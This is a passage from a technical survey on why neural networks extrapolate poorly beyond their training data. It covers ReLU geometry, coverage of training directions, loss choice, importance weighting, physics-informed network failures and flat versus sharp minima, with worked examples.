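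They did not measure how the number of points affected the error outside the interval, but the effect can be estimated from the geometry. Beyond x = 3 the prediction follows the last straight piece. If a network simply joined five evenly spaced points, that piece would have a slope of 4.5, and the error at x = 6 would be 13.5. With thirteen equal pieces the slope is 5.5 and the error 10.4. More points and more units bring the slope closer to 6 and the error closer to 9, the error of the tangent. This is only a third less than with five points, even though the error inside the interval can shrink towards zero.

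The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of input variables. Rocha and colleagues give it as roughly ε^(−d/2) for an accuracy of ε in d variables. At ε = 0.01, that is about ten pieces for one variable and a million for six, and the training data have to determine the position of every piece.

### Covering every direction

A ReLU network can represent a linear target exactly, so the form of the model does not prevent it from extrapolating correctly. Xu and colleagues (Theorem 2) proved a condition on the training data under which a network with one hidden layer, in the neural tangent kernel regime, does so. If the training distribution's support contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, the network's prediction converges to the linear target at every input, however far away, as the number of examples grows.

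A small cube centred on the origin meets this condition, but a huge cube that contains only positive values does not. For this kind of target, then, the directions of the training points matter in the limit, not the width of their range.

The simplest case, a network with one input and no biases, shows why a ReLU network needs training data on both sides of zero. The network's output is one straight line to the right of zero and another to the left, and different hidden units produce the two lines. Positive examples determine only the slope on the right, so in the theorem's idealised setting, training on them alone leaves the left side exactly as it was before training. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem because it uses one slope for both sides.

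Linear regression without a constant term needs d examples to determine a linear function of d variables. Xu and colleagues prove that twice as many are enough for the idealised network, if the inputs are d perpendicular vectors of equal length and their opposites. They checked this by exact calculation for infinitely wide networks on 100 such training sets, and the test error was zero up to rounding.

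#### Removing directions from the training set

The experiments on ordinary networks used 10,000 examples of linear targets with 1, 2 or 32 inputs. The training inputs ran from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10, and the test inputs ran from −20 to 20 or from −50 to 50. Further experiments restricted the training inputs but kept the same test inputs. In some training sets, the first input was always 0.1. In others, some or all of the inputs were only positive or only negative. The extrapolation error was small when the training data surrounded the origin and much larger when the data was missing some directions from it.

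The training sets with a constant input are less interesting, because no method can learn the effect of an input that never changes. Linear regression would have recovered the target from the sets with restricted signs, so the failure on those sets is specific to the network.

Restricting an input to positive values also halves its range, which might have caused the error instead. But an input running from −5 to 5 covers the same width as one running from 0 to 10, and the networks extrapolated well from data on both sides of zero. Linear targets are also easy to fit in any of these regions, so poor in-domain fits probably don't explain the error. Of the data properties in this section, direction is the most likely to have been isolated as a cause, at least for ReLU networks and linear targets.

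Random points from all around the origin were enough to cover all directions, even without an example in each one. With 32 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations of positive and negative signs, and 10,000 examples can include only a tiny fraction of them.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the same condition may explain why accidental correlations in training data harm extrapolation. If camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, the combination of a camel and grass is a missing direction. This is an analogy that their experiments on linear targets don't test.

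#### Which graphs to train on

For the task of finding the largest number of connections at any node, they define "varied enough" precisely. They describe each training graph with four numbers: the largest and smallest numbers of connections at a node, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. They prove that a simplified network extrapolates successfully if the training set includes four graphs whose lists of numbers are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others.

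Rings do not satisfy this condition. Every node in a ring has two connections, so a ring of n nodes gives the list (2n, 2n, 2, 2). Any such list is a weighted sum of the lists for two other rings, so adding more rings would not help. In experiments with full networks trained on rings, chains, trees, complete graphs and other types of graph, only the types that satisfied the condition led to successful extrapolation.

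They also trained networks to find shortest paths on 10,000 random graphs, varying the probability of an edge between two nodes from 0.05 to 1. The extrapolation error was high for very sparse and very dense training graphs and lower in between. This is weaker evidence for the effect of variety itself, because the test graphs had edge probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, so training graphs in the middle of the range were also the most similar to them.

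### Sampling inside a cube and testing outside it

The theorem of Adcock and colleagues mentioned earlier covers curved targets smooth enough that more points in the same region reduce the error outside it. They rescale each input to run from −1 to 1, draw m training points at random from the resulting cube, and test on a larger box. The target must be smooth for complex as well as real values of the variables, and the condition depends on how far each variable can go before the target stops being smooth, for instance because a formula divides by zero.

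Suppose variable i can go as far as 1 + δᵢ, and every side of the test box is ω times as long as the training range. Let z = ω + √(ω² − 1), as in the polynomial bounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors and noise, the theory guarantees an error that shrinks like m^(−q), for some q > 0, if

(z^(1+2q) − 1) · Σ 1/δᵢ < 1

If the network breaks down just past a variable's training range, that variable has a small δᵢ and adds a large term to the sum. Variables that hardly affect the target usually have a large δᵢ and add almost nothing. The condition is harder to meet when the test box is larger or the rate q is higher.

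One test function has 32 variables and is a product of factors proportional to 1/(xᵢ + 1 + 2i²), so δᵢ is 2i². The condition guarantees a rate of up to about 0.78 at ω = 1.05, 0.41 at 1.1 and 0.15 at 1.2, but no rate once ω reaches 1.343.

#### Where the experiments beat the theory

Adcock and colleagues fitted this function with polynomials, using an efficient method that has no theoretical guarantee. The error on every larger box fell faster than predicted, and it kept falling at ω = 1.6 and 1.8, where the theory predicts no convergence. The function remains smooth up to ω = 3, so the condition seems stricter than necessary, at least for this function.

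In another test, the side of the box in the i-th variable was i^b times the training range, so the box was longer in later variables. The theory covers values of b below 0.562, but the polynomials also converged at b = 0.8, where the test range in the last of the 32 variables is 16 times as long as the training range.

This extrapolation is less remarkable than it sounds because the function barely depends on the extended variable. That variable's factor in the product changes by less than 1% in either direction over the whole extended range, while the factor for the first variable, whose range was not extended, varies twofold. The general effect, which the paper calls a "blessing of high dimensionality", depends on most of the dimensions mattering very little.

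#### Measured rates for networks

They also trained ordinary fully connected networks, with 15 layers of 150 tanh units, on two standard engineering formulas, one for an electrical circuit with six inputs and one for a piston with seven. The error followed a power law in the number of training points both inside and outside the training range.

| Function | Test range, relative to training | Rate q | Extra data needed to halve the error |
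|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 1.0 | 0.40 | 5.7 times as much |
| Circuit | 1.3 | 0.19 | 38 times as much |
| Piston | 1.0 | 0.44 | 4.8 times as much |
| Piston | 1.4 | 0.21 | 27 times as much |

More points therefore helped outside the training range, but many more were needed. The larger boxes include the training cube, which contained about 21% of the circuit's test points and 9% of the piston's, so the figures somewhat understate the difficulty of predicting outside the range.

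These networks extrapolated much further than the theory can explain. The circuit formula breaks down at 1.40 times the training range in two variables, and the piston formula at 1.5 times in two variables. With the published limits for all the variables, the condition gives a guarantee only up to about 1.01 times the training range for either function. The theorem also requires specially constructed hidden layers, which these networks lacked.

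The experiment changed only the number of training points and kept the architecture and test boxes the same. But extra points also reduced the in-domain error, so the experiment cannot show that their number has a separate effect on extrapolation. With 100 times as much data, the ratio of the error on the larger box to the in-domain error grew by a factor of about 2.6 for the circuit and 2.9 for the piston.

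Adcock and colleagues found the same pattern for neural operators that predict fluid pressure in porous ground from a map of how easily fluid flows through it. They trained the operators on smooth maps and tested them on maps with sharp jumps between regions. The test error still fell as the number of training maps grew, but slowly.

#### Two apparently conflicting results

Distance accounts for much of why more points reduce the error outside the training range here, while ReLU networks trained on 20,000 examples failed on quadratic and cosine targets. Xu and colleagues tested those networks on ranges between 2 and 20 times as wide as the training range, compared with 1.3 and 1.4 times here. For x², a prediction that continues along the tangent at the edge of the training range is off by 5% at 1.3 times the range, 25% at twice the range and 90% at 20 times the range. A network's predictions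 can follow the curve for a short distance past the edge and still become straight or flat further out.

The studies also used different activation functions and targets, so they don't show how far the benefit of extra points extends. They don't show whether the power law would continue with much larger training sets either.

#### Noise

If each training value can be wrong by up to χ, the guarantee of Adcock and colleagues improves with more points only up to a certain number, then gets worse, because the noise term in their bound grows with the number of points. The guarantee has to hold even for errors chosen by an adversary, which need not average out. In the straight-line formula, the errors are independent and average out as n grows.

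For a target smooth enough for q = 1, the best guaranteed error is then about χ^(2/3), ignoring constants. Data accurate to one part in a thousand would give an error of about 0.01. They suspect that this limit comes from their method or its analysis and that another method might do better. Ordinary random noise would probably do less harm.

### How many points are enough

The number of points needed depends heavily on the target. Aguilar and colleagues studied targets that are periodic in d variables and gave their networks the exact periodic features. The networks extrapolated successfully only with at least about 4^d training points, as many as in a grid with four values per variable. This comes to 256 points for four variables, 4,096 for six and about a million for ten.

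This threshold on the number of training points is a requirement for interpolation, because periodic features map the test inputs into the training range. With too few points, the network doesn't learn the function even within one period, and the same errors recur in all the other periods. The result therefore doesn't identify a cause specific to extrapolation.

The 4^d figure also isn't a general law about dimension. Part of the target in these tests is a product of sines, in which every variable matters equally and changes the effect of all the others. For 32 variables, 4^d is about 18 billion billion. Yet Adcock and colleagues' polynomials converged for a 32-variable function in which most of the variables have little influence. In Xu and colleagues' idealised setting, a linear target in 32 variables needs only 64 well-chosen examples. An engineer who knows only the number of inputs can't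 tell which of these cases applies.

### Density near the edge

In the straight-line example, moving all the points to the two ends of the interval reduced the variance at x = 5 from 76 to 26 units, with the same number of points and the same range. If the density of points instead falls steadily from the centre to zero at −1 and 1, s² drops to 1/6 and the variance rises to 151 units. Many real datasets thin out towards the edges in this way, so sparse data there is a plausible cause of extrapolation error.

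None of the experiments discussed so far isolates the effect of the density of training points. The study that added synthetic points in sparse regions also added wrong labels, because a model supplied them. Aguilar and colleagues varied the number of points in a strip just outside the training domain, but they used those points only to choose between fitted models, not to train them. The experiments that removed directions completely changed where the data lay.

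A simple, direct test would be to train the same network on x² at 200 points between −3 and 3, spaced evenly in one case and crowded towards the ends in the other, with several seeds for each. It would be hard to keep the in-domain error equal, because moving points to the ends leaves the middle less well covered. Giving both training sets enough points for a close fit throughout would help, but it would also shrink the effect under study.

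For a ReLU network on this target, any benefit should be largest, relative to the total error, just past the edge. Suppose extra points near x = 3 correct an error of 0.2 in the final slope. At x = 3.1 this removes up to 0.02 of error, more than the 0.01 that comes from the target's curvature. At x = 6 it removes up to 0.6, but the curvature contributes 9.

"Near the edge" has a less clear meaning when there are many inputs. If points are spread evenly through a cube with one dimension per input, then with one input, 5% of them lie in the outermost twentieth of the range, half at each end. With 32 inputs, 81% of the points have at least one value that extreme. Most points are therefore near some face of the cube, although only 2.5% are near any particular face.

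## The loss: which errors it weighs and where it is computed

Someone who can't collect more points near the edge of the training domain can give the existing ones a larger weight in the loss. The loss also sets how steeply the penalty rises with the size of an error. In physics-informed networks, the loss includes violations of a known equation, which can be computed at inputs without data.

### Squared, absolute and Huber loss

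Let e be the difference between a prediction and the training value. Squared loss is e² and absolute loss is |e|. Huber loss is ½e² when |e| is at most a threshold δ, and δ|e| − ½δ² when |e| is larger, so it is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. According to the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), the usual reason for choosing absolute or Huber loss is that a few badly wrong training values can have too much influence under squared loss.

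The table shows the effect in a model that can only predict a constant. It gives the best constant for the training values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10.

| Loss | Best constant |
|---|---|
| Squared | 2 (the mean) |
| Absolute | 0 (the median) |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 0.25 |

For Huber loss with a threshold of 1, raising a small constant c increases the loss on each of the four zeros at rate c and lowers the loss on the 10 at rate 1. These balance when 4c = 1, so the best constant is 0.25. With a threshold of 8 or more, the best constant is 2, as for squared loss. A network that reverts to the best constant on unfamiliar inputs, as many image and text networks do, should therefore approach a value that depends on the loss.

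### A perfect fit removes the difference

All three losses are zero when the prediction is exact and positive otherwise. If the data contain no noise and the network can fit them perfectly, the same networks therefore reach the minimum of zero on all three. Those networks can still differ outside the training domain. If two losses lead to different predictions there, the difference must come from the path training took.

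For linear models with more parameters than examples, the loss can change the path gradient descent takes without changing which perfect fit it reaches. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that when gradient descent fits such a model perfectly, it reaches the perfect fit closest to the starting parameters, for any loss with a single minimum at zero error. This is because each step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The loss affects only the weights in that sum, and only one perfect fit can be reached by adding such sums to the starting parameters.

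One of their examples has a single training point, with input (1, 2) and output 1. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The prediction at the input (10, 0) depends on how training proceeds:

| Training method | Start | Final parameters | Prediction at (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 2 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 6 |
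| Multiplicative updates | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) | 5 |

Replacing squared loss with Huber loss changes none of these numbers, but changing the starting point or the optimiser does change them. Absolute loss also leads to the same solutions if training converges, but convergence requires reducing the step size during training, because the slope of absolute loss doesn't shrink as the error approaches zero.

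In an ordinary neural network, the effect of each example on the output changes as the parameters change, so the path taken during training could matter. No published experiment seems to have tested this by changing only the penalty and measuring extrapolation error. *Feature Noise Resilient for QoS Prediction with Probabilistic Deep Supervision* (2023) changed only the penalty in a model that predicts the response times of online services. Squared loss did clearly worse than the other two penalties because a few response times were extremely long, so the result concerns outliers rather than extrapolation. An option-pricing study discussed later switched to Huber loss but also changed other things.

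### Noise and imperfect fits

When a perfect fit is impossible, the losses have different minima, and their predictions can also differ outside the training domain. Suppose each measurement at x is x times a random factor drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and median 0.69. With plenty of data, squared loss gives a line of slope 1 and absolute loss gives a line of slope 0.69. At x = 6 they predict 6 and 4.2, and the gap grows with x. Which prediction is correct depends on whether the target function is the mean or the median.

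Even inside the training domain, Huber loss can fail to determine a single best prediction. If half the target values at some input are −10 and half are 10, every constant between −9 and 9 minimises Huber loss with threshold 1, while only 0 minimises squared loss. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) proves that this kind of mismatch between the two losses can occur when no target values lie close enough to their mean.

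Changing the loss may help very little if the misfit comes from the shape of the model. For example, the best straight line for x² between 0 and 3 is 3x − 1.5 under squared loss and 3x − 1.69 under absolute loss. At x = 6, where the true value is 36, the two lines predict 16.5 and 16.3.

### Importance weights

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed a way to correct for covariate shift. Let p_train and p_test be the densities of the training and test inputs. Each training example gets the importance weight

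w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

In the average over training inputs, p_train then cancels:

∫ w(x) ℓ(x) p_train(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) p_test(x) dx

The weighted training loss therefore estimates the test loss, using only training examples.

This weighting helps a model that cannot fit the target everywhere. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and the test inputs between 2 and 3, the weight is 3 on the test range and 0 elsewhere. For the target x², the best straight line changes from 3x − 1.5 to 5x − 6.17, and its mean squared error on the test range falls from 0.45 to 0.006. The weighting does not improve a model that already fits x² between 0 and 3.

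#### Where the weights do not exist

Now suppose the test inputs are spread between 2 and 4. The weight is 1.5 between 2 and 3, but between 3 and 4 the formula divides by zero. The weighted loss therefore covers only the half of the test inputs below 3. If all the test inputs lie beyond 3, every training example has weight zero, so the loss is zero for every network.

In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that the importance-weighted loss underestimates the true test loss of every classifier if part of the test distribution lies outside the training support and the loss is always positive. In a small demonstration, they trained on two squares of a two-by-two grid and tested on all four. Importance weighting worked in one example and failed completely in another, presumably because the rule learned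 from the two training squares held in the other two only in the first example.

Their remedy uses a small labelled sample from the test distribution. It reweights the training data where the supports of the training and test distributions overlap, and adds the sample's examples from outside the training support to the training set. The network then has data in the new region, so the method avoids extrapolation and doesn't show how to extrapolate better.

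Weights can be useless even when they are defined. If the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the test inputs follow the same distribution shifted by 3, the weight is e^(3x − 4.5), which is 0.01 at x = 0 and 90 at x = 3. Half the test inputs lie above 3, but a training set of 1,000 examples has only one or two there, so the weighted loss depends almost entirely on a few points.

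### Do weights matter in large networks?

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that importance weights can stop mattering even inside the training domain. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They weighted the two categories in 17 ratios, from 256:1 to 1:256, and used nine random seeds for each ratio.

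Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weight ratios. The same happened on images from outside the training domain, which were photographs of eight other categories and random noise. Networks trained with different loss weights agreed on 82% of the test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their seed. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on majority votes over nine seeds, which remove much of the random variation.

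Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower the cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its outputs. In linear models, the boundary between the categories then approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how heavily the loss weights them. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed this explanation into a formal theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

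Byrd and Lipton also found several conditions that preserve an effect:

- A penalty on large parameters, known as L2 regularisation, partly restored the effect of the weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.
- In a residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections, the effect persisted with batch normalisation and vanished without it.
- Removing examples of one category shifted the predictions towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.
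- Training had to be very long for the effect to disappear. A language model that people usually train for three or four passes needed more than 100.

In practice, then, importance weights may still have an effect because training stops early. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found consistent results. Both studies weighted categories, so neither directly tests weights for covariate shift in regression.

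#### The same result for regression

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers squared loss. For linear models with more parameters than examples, its proof uses the argument described above for penalties. The weights change the size of each example's contribution but not the single perfect fit that training can reach. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, a linear model reached the same parameters with and without weights.

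They extend the result to very wide networks trained until they fit the data. As the width grows, the difference between the predictions from weighted and unweighted training shrinks towards zero at every test input of length at most 1, including inputs outside the training domain. Regularisation changes this only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit noticeably. If the training loss still falls below ε, the two predictions differ by at most an amount of order √ε.

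The theorem also implies that Huber and squared loss lead very wide networks to the same predictions, subject to a technical condition on step sizes. For an error e, the slope of Huber loss equals the slope of ½e² when |e| is at most δ, and is δ/|e| times that slope when |e| is larger. Training with Huber loss is therefore the same as training with squared loss while temporarily giving less weight to examples with large errors. The theorem allows weights to change during training if they settle at positive values, and here they all settle at 1 once the errors are small. Predictions could still differ in networks of ordinary width or when training stops early.

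Weights remain useful for models that can't fit everything. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies predictors that combine a fixed set of features. Under stated conditions and with enough data, weights computed from a suitable summary of the input give a lower expected test error than weights computed from the full input. Using a summary can also define weights where they were previously undefined. For a sine wave, for example, weights based on the periodic features described earlier are defined even for inputs beyond the training range.

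### The residual loss of a physics-informed network

Suppose that u(x, t) describes a quantity such as temperature at position x and time t, and that it satisfies a known equation

∂u/∂t + N(u) = 0

where N(u) stands for the terms that involve u and its derivatives in space. The residual r(x, t) is the value of the left-hand side when the network's output replaces u. For the true solution it is zero everywhere. Software can differentiate the network exactly, so computing r doesn't require knowing the solution. The total loss is

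(average squared error on data) + λ · (average of r² over the collocation points)

The data often consist only of the initial state and the values at the spatial boundaries. The number λ sets how much violations of the equation count compared with errors on the data.

The residual weighs errors differently from an ordinary loss. Adding 0.001·sin(100x) to the output changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its second derivative by up to 10. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) found that equations with high derivatives amplify noise in the training updates in this way, especially early in training. By contrast, for a linear equation with no source term, an error that satisfies the equation adds nothing to the residual. For du/dt = −u with u(0) = 1, the function 2e^(−t) is twice the true solution but has zero residual everywhere, so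 the error can be detected only from the initial value.

#### Data region and collocation region

The data and the collocation points can cover different regions. If the data cover only t = 0 and the collocation points run from t = 0 to 1, a prediction at t = 0.5 is outside the data but inside the region where training computes the loss. A prediction at t = 2 is outside both.

A network trained on an equation may not satisfy it everywhere, because the network represents a solution and the equation appears only in the loss. In the example du/dt = −u, the loss is computed only up to t = 1. Adding any multiple of max(0, t − 1)² to the network's output changes nothing up to that time, so the loss stays the same. The equation has only one correct continuation beyond t = 1, but training does not enforce it.

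If the equation is known at later times, the simplest remedy is to put collocation points there too. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) analyses the case in which measurements cover only part of the region and the equation covers all of it. It proves that, with suitable regularisation, the network's average error in the part with measurements goes to zero as data and collocation points increase. For the rest of the region, it proves only that, in the same limit, the network violates the equation no more overall than the true solution does. This bound is tighter when the equation is more accurate.

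### Failures inside the collocation region

Collocation points don't guarantee that training will find the solution. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, studied simple equations with known solutions, including convection, in which an initial wave sin x travels at speed β without changing shape. They used networks with four layers of 50 tanh units, tried many learning rates and averaged results over at least ten seeds.

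The networks did well at low speeds, but the relative error reached nearly 100% above β = 10. They fitted the start of the period and failed later, so the error looked like extrapolation error even though the collocation points covered the whole period. To test whether too small a network caused this, Krishnapriyan and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the training. For convection, they trained first at a low speed, then at successively higher speeds up to the desired one, starting each run from the previous run's parameters. For a reaction-diffusion equation (with diffusion coefficient ν), they trained on one short time step after another, with the same total number of collocation points.

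| Equation | Ordinary training | Gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| Convection, β = 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| Convection, β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 2 | 51% | 1.2% |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 6 | 96% | 1.7% |

The convection result is the stronger evidence because the final equation and architecture were the same as in ordinary training. The network could therefore represent a good solution that ordinary training had failed to find. Splitting the period into time steps also makes each task simpler, so the reaction–diffusion result is weaker evidence about whether the network was large enough for the whole period.

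Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute the failures to the shape of the loss. Their plots of the loss around trained networks became more rugged as β or λ increased. Lowering λ made the loss smoother, but the resulting solutions violated the equation. Follow-up work described by Berkeley Lab found that moving collocation points to high-error areas during training, without adding more points, could also improve accuracy considerably.

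*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) disputes part of this account. It argues that failed networks lie in the same valley of the loss as the true solution, rather than in a separate one, and that training stops before reaching that solution. It proposes calculating with about 16 significant digits instead of the usual 7. Both explanations attribute the failure to optimisation, not to what the network can represent.

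### Failures beyond the collocation region

In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) trained networks on four equations, with collocation points at times from 0 to 0.5, and tested them up to t = 1. The errors were close to zero up to t = 0.5, so poor optimisation inside the training region can't explain the failures beyond it.

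For a diffusion equation and a diffusion-reaction equation, the predictions stayed close to the solution up to t = 1. The errors were much larger for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes the separation of two phases. On all four, the relative error grew roughly exponentially after t = 0.5. Once a network fitted the training period, adding layers, units, collocation points or training time, or replacing tanh with a sine activation, made little difference to the later error.

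#### High frequencies

Earlier work had suspected that high frequencies in the solution cause the failure, because networks learn rapid oscillations more slowly than gradual changes. To test this, Fesser and colleagues constructed equations with the solution

u(x, t) = e^(−t) · (sin x + ½ sin 2x + … + (1/K) sin Kx)

Increasing K adds higher frequencies without altering how the solution changes over time. The networks still extrapolated well, although larger K required larger networks. In one case with K = 20, the highest frequency was similar to that in the Allen–Cahn solution, and extrapolation was nearly perfect.

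They also tried networks with feature maps designed to make high frequencies easier to learn. On Burgers' equation, the relative error beyond t = 0.5 was 53% without these maps and between 54% and 80% with them. Most of the error was in the low frequencies. Together, these experiments are good evidence that high frequencies alone don't cause the failure.

#### A changing spectrum

Fesser and colleagues propose that changes in the solution's spectrum over time cause poor extrapolation. A Fourier spectrum gives the strength of each spatial frequency in the solution. In both diffusion examples, every frequency fades at the same rate, so their relative strengths stay fixed, but in the Burgers and Allen–Cahn solutions, strength moves between frequencies. To measure this, they scaled each spectrum to sum to 1 and computed the Wasserstein distance between the spectra at different times. The distance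 was zero for the two equations with good extrapolation and clearly positive for the other two.

This is a correlation across four equations, which also differ in other ways. In both successful cases, the solution is a fixed shape multiplied by e^(−t), so the network only has to continue one smooth, slowly decaying factor. The constructed solutions have the same form. An experiment would have to vary only the amount of spectral change to separate its effect from the difficulty of continuing the solution in time.

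Convection shows that a fixed spectrum isn't enough for good extrapolation. The wave sin(x − βt) keeps the same frequency and amplitude over time, so its spectral distance is zero. But at any fixed position it is a sine wave in time, and tanh networks don't continue sine waves beyond their training range.

When Fesser and colleagues made the solution decay faster by replacing e^(−t) with e^(−Mt) and increasing M, the relative error rose more than it did when they added frequencies. Part of this rise comes from using relative error as the measure. At t = 1, the solution is 90 times smaller for M = 5.5 than for M = 1, so the same absolute error is 90 times larger in relative terms.

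#### Starting from related equations

In another experiment on Burgers' equation, Fesser and colleagues trained a network on three other viscosities, then retrained only its last layer on the new equation. When all training was limited to times up to 0.5, this reduced the error at later times by 51% on average compared with training from scratch. When the first stage covered times up to 1, the reduction was 82%, but that network had already trained on the later period for similar equations.

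The in-domain loss rose from 0.002 to 0.083 in the first case and to 0.033 in the second, so a better fit doesn't explain the improvement. The procedure alters both the starting parameters and the number of parameters that can still change, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

More recent work has not settled why these networks fail at later times. In *SPINN* (2025), a physics-informed network for simulating dark matter was trained up to about t = 3. It agreed with a numerical solution until t = 4 and then deviated. *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (2025) computes the training loss on the first half of the period, uses the error on the next 30% to decide when to stop training, and tests on the final 20%. The stopping point therefore depends on information from beyond the collocation region. *Enhancing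 neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions* (2026) still lists long time spans among the main difficulties in training physics-informed networks.

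## Sensitivity of predictions to the network's parameters

Many parameter settings bring the training loss almost equally close to its minimum, whatever the loss function. Researchers have linked extrapolation error to the shape of the loss around the trained parameters in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One claim is that sharp minima generalise badly when the inputs shift. A minimum is sharp if the training loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. The other claim attributes the problem to flat directions of the training loss, because some parameter changes that hardly affect this loss greatly affect predictions outside the training domain.

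### How far a prediction can move

The second claim follows from a short calculation. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and let u be a small change in the parameters. The slope of the loss is zero there, so the loss rises by about ½uᵀHu, where H is the curvature, or Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The prediction at an input x changes by about gᵀu, where g is the gradient of that prediction with respect to the parameters.

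Now let the training loss rise by at most e. At the change u that moves the prediction furthest, every parameter must give the same change in prediction per unit of extra loss, which makes Hu proportional to g. So u is a multiple of H⁻¹g, and using up the whole allowance e fixes the multiple. The largest change in the prediction is

√(2e · gᵀH⁻¹g)

H has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own curvature λⱼ. If gⱼ is the part of g that lies along direction j, then

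gᵀH⁻¹g = Σ gⱼ²/λⱼ

A direction in parameter space contributes a lot if moving along it changes the prediction at x but hardly changes the training loss. Sharp directions contribute little because their large λⱼ is in the denominator.

If λⱼ is zero and gⱼ is not, the formula gives no limit. In the x² example, the output weight of the unit max(0, x − 3) is such a direction, because changing it affects the prediction at x = 6 but not the training loss. In other cases, the formula holds only for changes small enough that the loss is still roughly quadratic and the prediction roughly linear in the parameters.

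### A two-parameter example

In a simple example, a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its inputs vary independently in the training data, with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. Changing the weights by u₁ and u₂ raises the mean squared error by u₁² + 0.01u₂², so the error has a curvature of 2 along w₁ and 0.02 along w₂. If the error may rise by at most 0.0001, w₁ alone can move by up to 0.01, or w₂ alone by up to 0.1.

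The table gives the largest change in the prediction at the input (3, 3), where g is also (3, 3), for these curvatures and three variations.

| Curvature for w₁ | Curvature for w₂ | Largest change at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.301 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.042 |

Making the flat direction a hundred times flatter increases the freedom tenfold, but making the sharp direction a hundred times sharper barely changes it. In the last row, x₂ varies as much as x₁ in training, and the extra curvature tightly constrains w₂.

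For a straight line fitted to inputs between −1 and 1, the formula gives √(e(1 + 3x²)). If e = σ²/n, this equals the spread due to noise found earlier.

### Where sharpness could matter

The argument for the sharp-minimum claim is that the loss on the new inputs usually has its minimum at different parameters from the training loss. If the trained parameters differ from those parameters by u, the loss on the new inputs exceeds its lowest value by about ½uᵀH′u, where H′ is the curvature of that loss. The same displacement therefore raises the loss more when the curvature is high.

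But H′ depends on the new inputs, and the training curvature H is only a substitute for it. The parameter displacement also tends to be largest in directions where H is small, because the training data hardly constrain the parameters there. The worst directions are therefore those in which the training loss is flat and the loss on the new inputs is steep. In the two-parameter example, if the standard deviation of x₂ rises from 0.1 to 1 after training, an error of 0.1 in w₂ adds 0.01 to the loss, a hundred times what it added in training. Adcock and colleagues' amplification factor compares similar quantities, but across whole functions instead of small parameter changes.

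Some evidence also counts against a general preference for flat minima. Göring and colleagues studied dynamical systems with two resting states and suggested that networks accurate in both basins lie in narrower minima than those accurate only in the training basin. The option-pricing study discussed later also uses an argument from curvature.

### The same function with a different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). If α is positive, max(0, αz) equals α·max(0, z). Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore changes the sharpness without changing any prediction, inside or outside the training domain.

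Two networks can compute the same function but differ in the curvature of their loss, as an example with a single unit shows. Let the network be a·max(0, wx), let the target be x, and let the training inputs be positive with an average square of 1. The loss is (aw − 1)², so every pair of positive weights with aw = 1 fits the training data perfectly. The largest curvature of the loss at such a pair is 2(a² + w²), which is 4 when both weights are 1 and about 200 when w is 10 and a is 0.1.

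Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided the Hessian there isn't zero, another minimum computes the same function and has arbitrarily large curvature. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the surrounding region in which the loss stays low. That volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network with nonzero weights in both layers, so all of these minima are equally flat by this definition.

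The objection does not apply to the sensitivity formula, because rescaling changes both g and H, and the changes cancel in gᵀH⁻¹g. In the one-unit network, the largest change in the prediction at a positive input x is x√e for either pair of weights. Flat directions contribute to the sensitivity only if the prediction changes along them. The one-unit network has a perfectly flat direction, along which w rises and a falls so that their product stays the same. No prediction changes along this direction, so g has no component in it.

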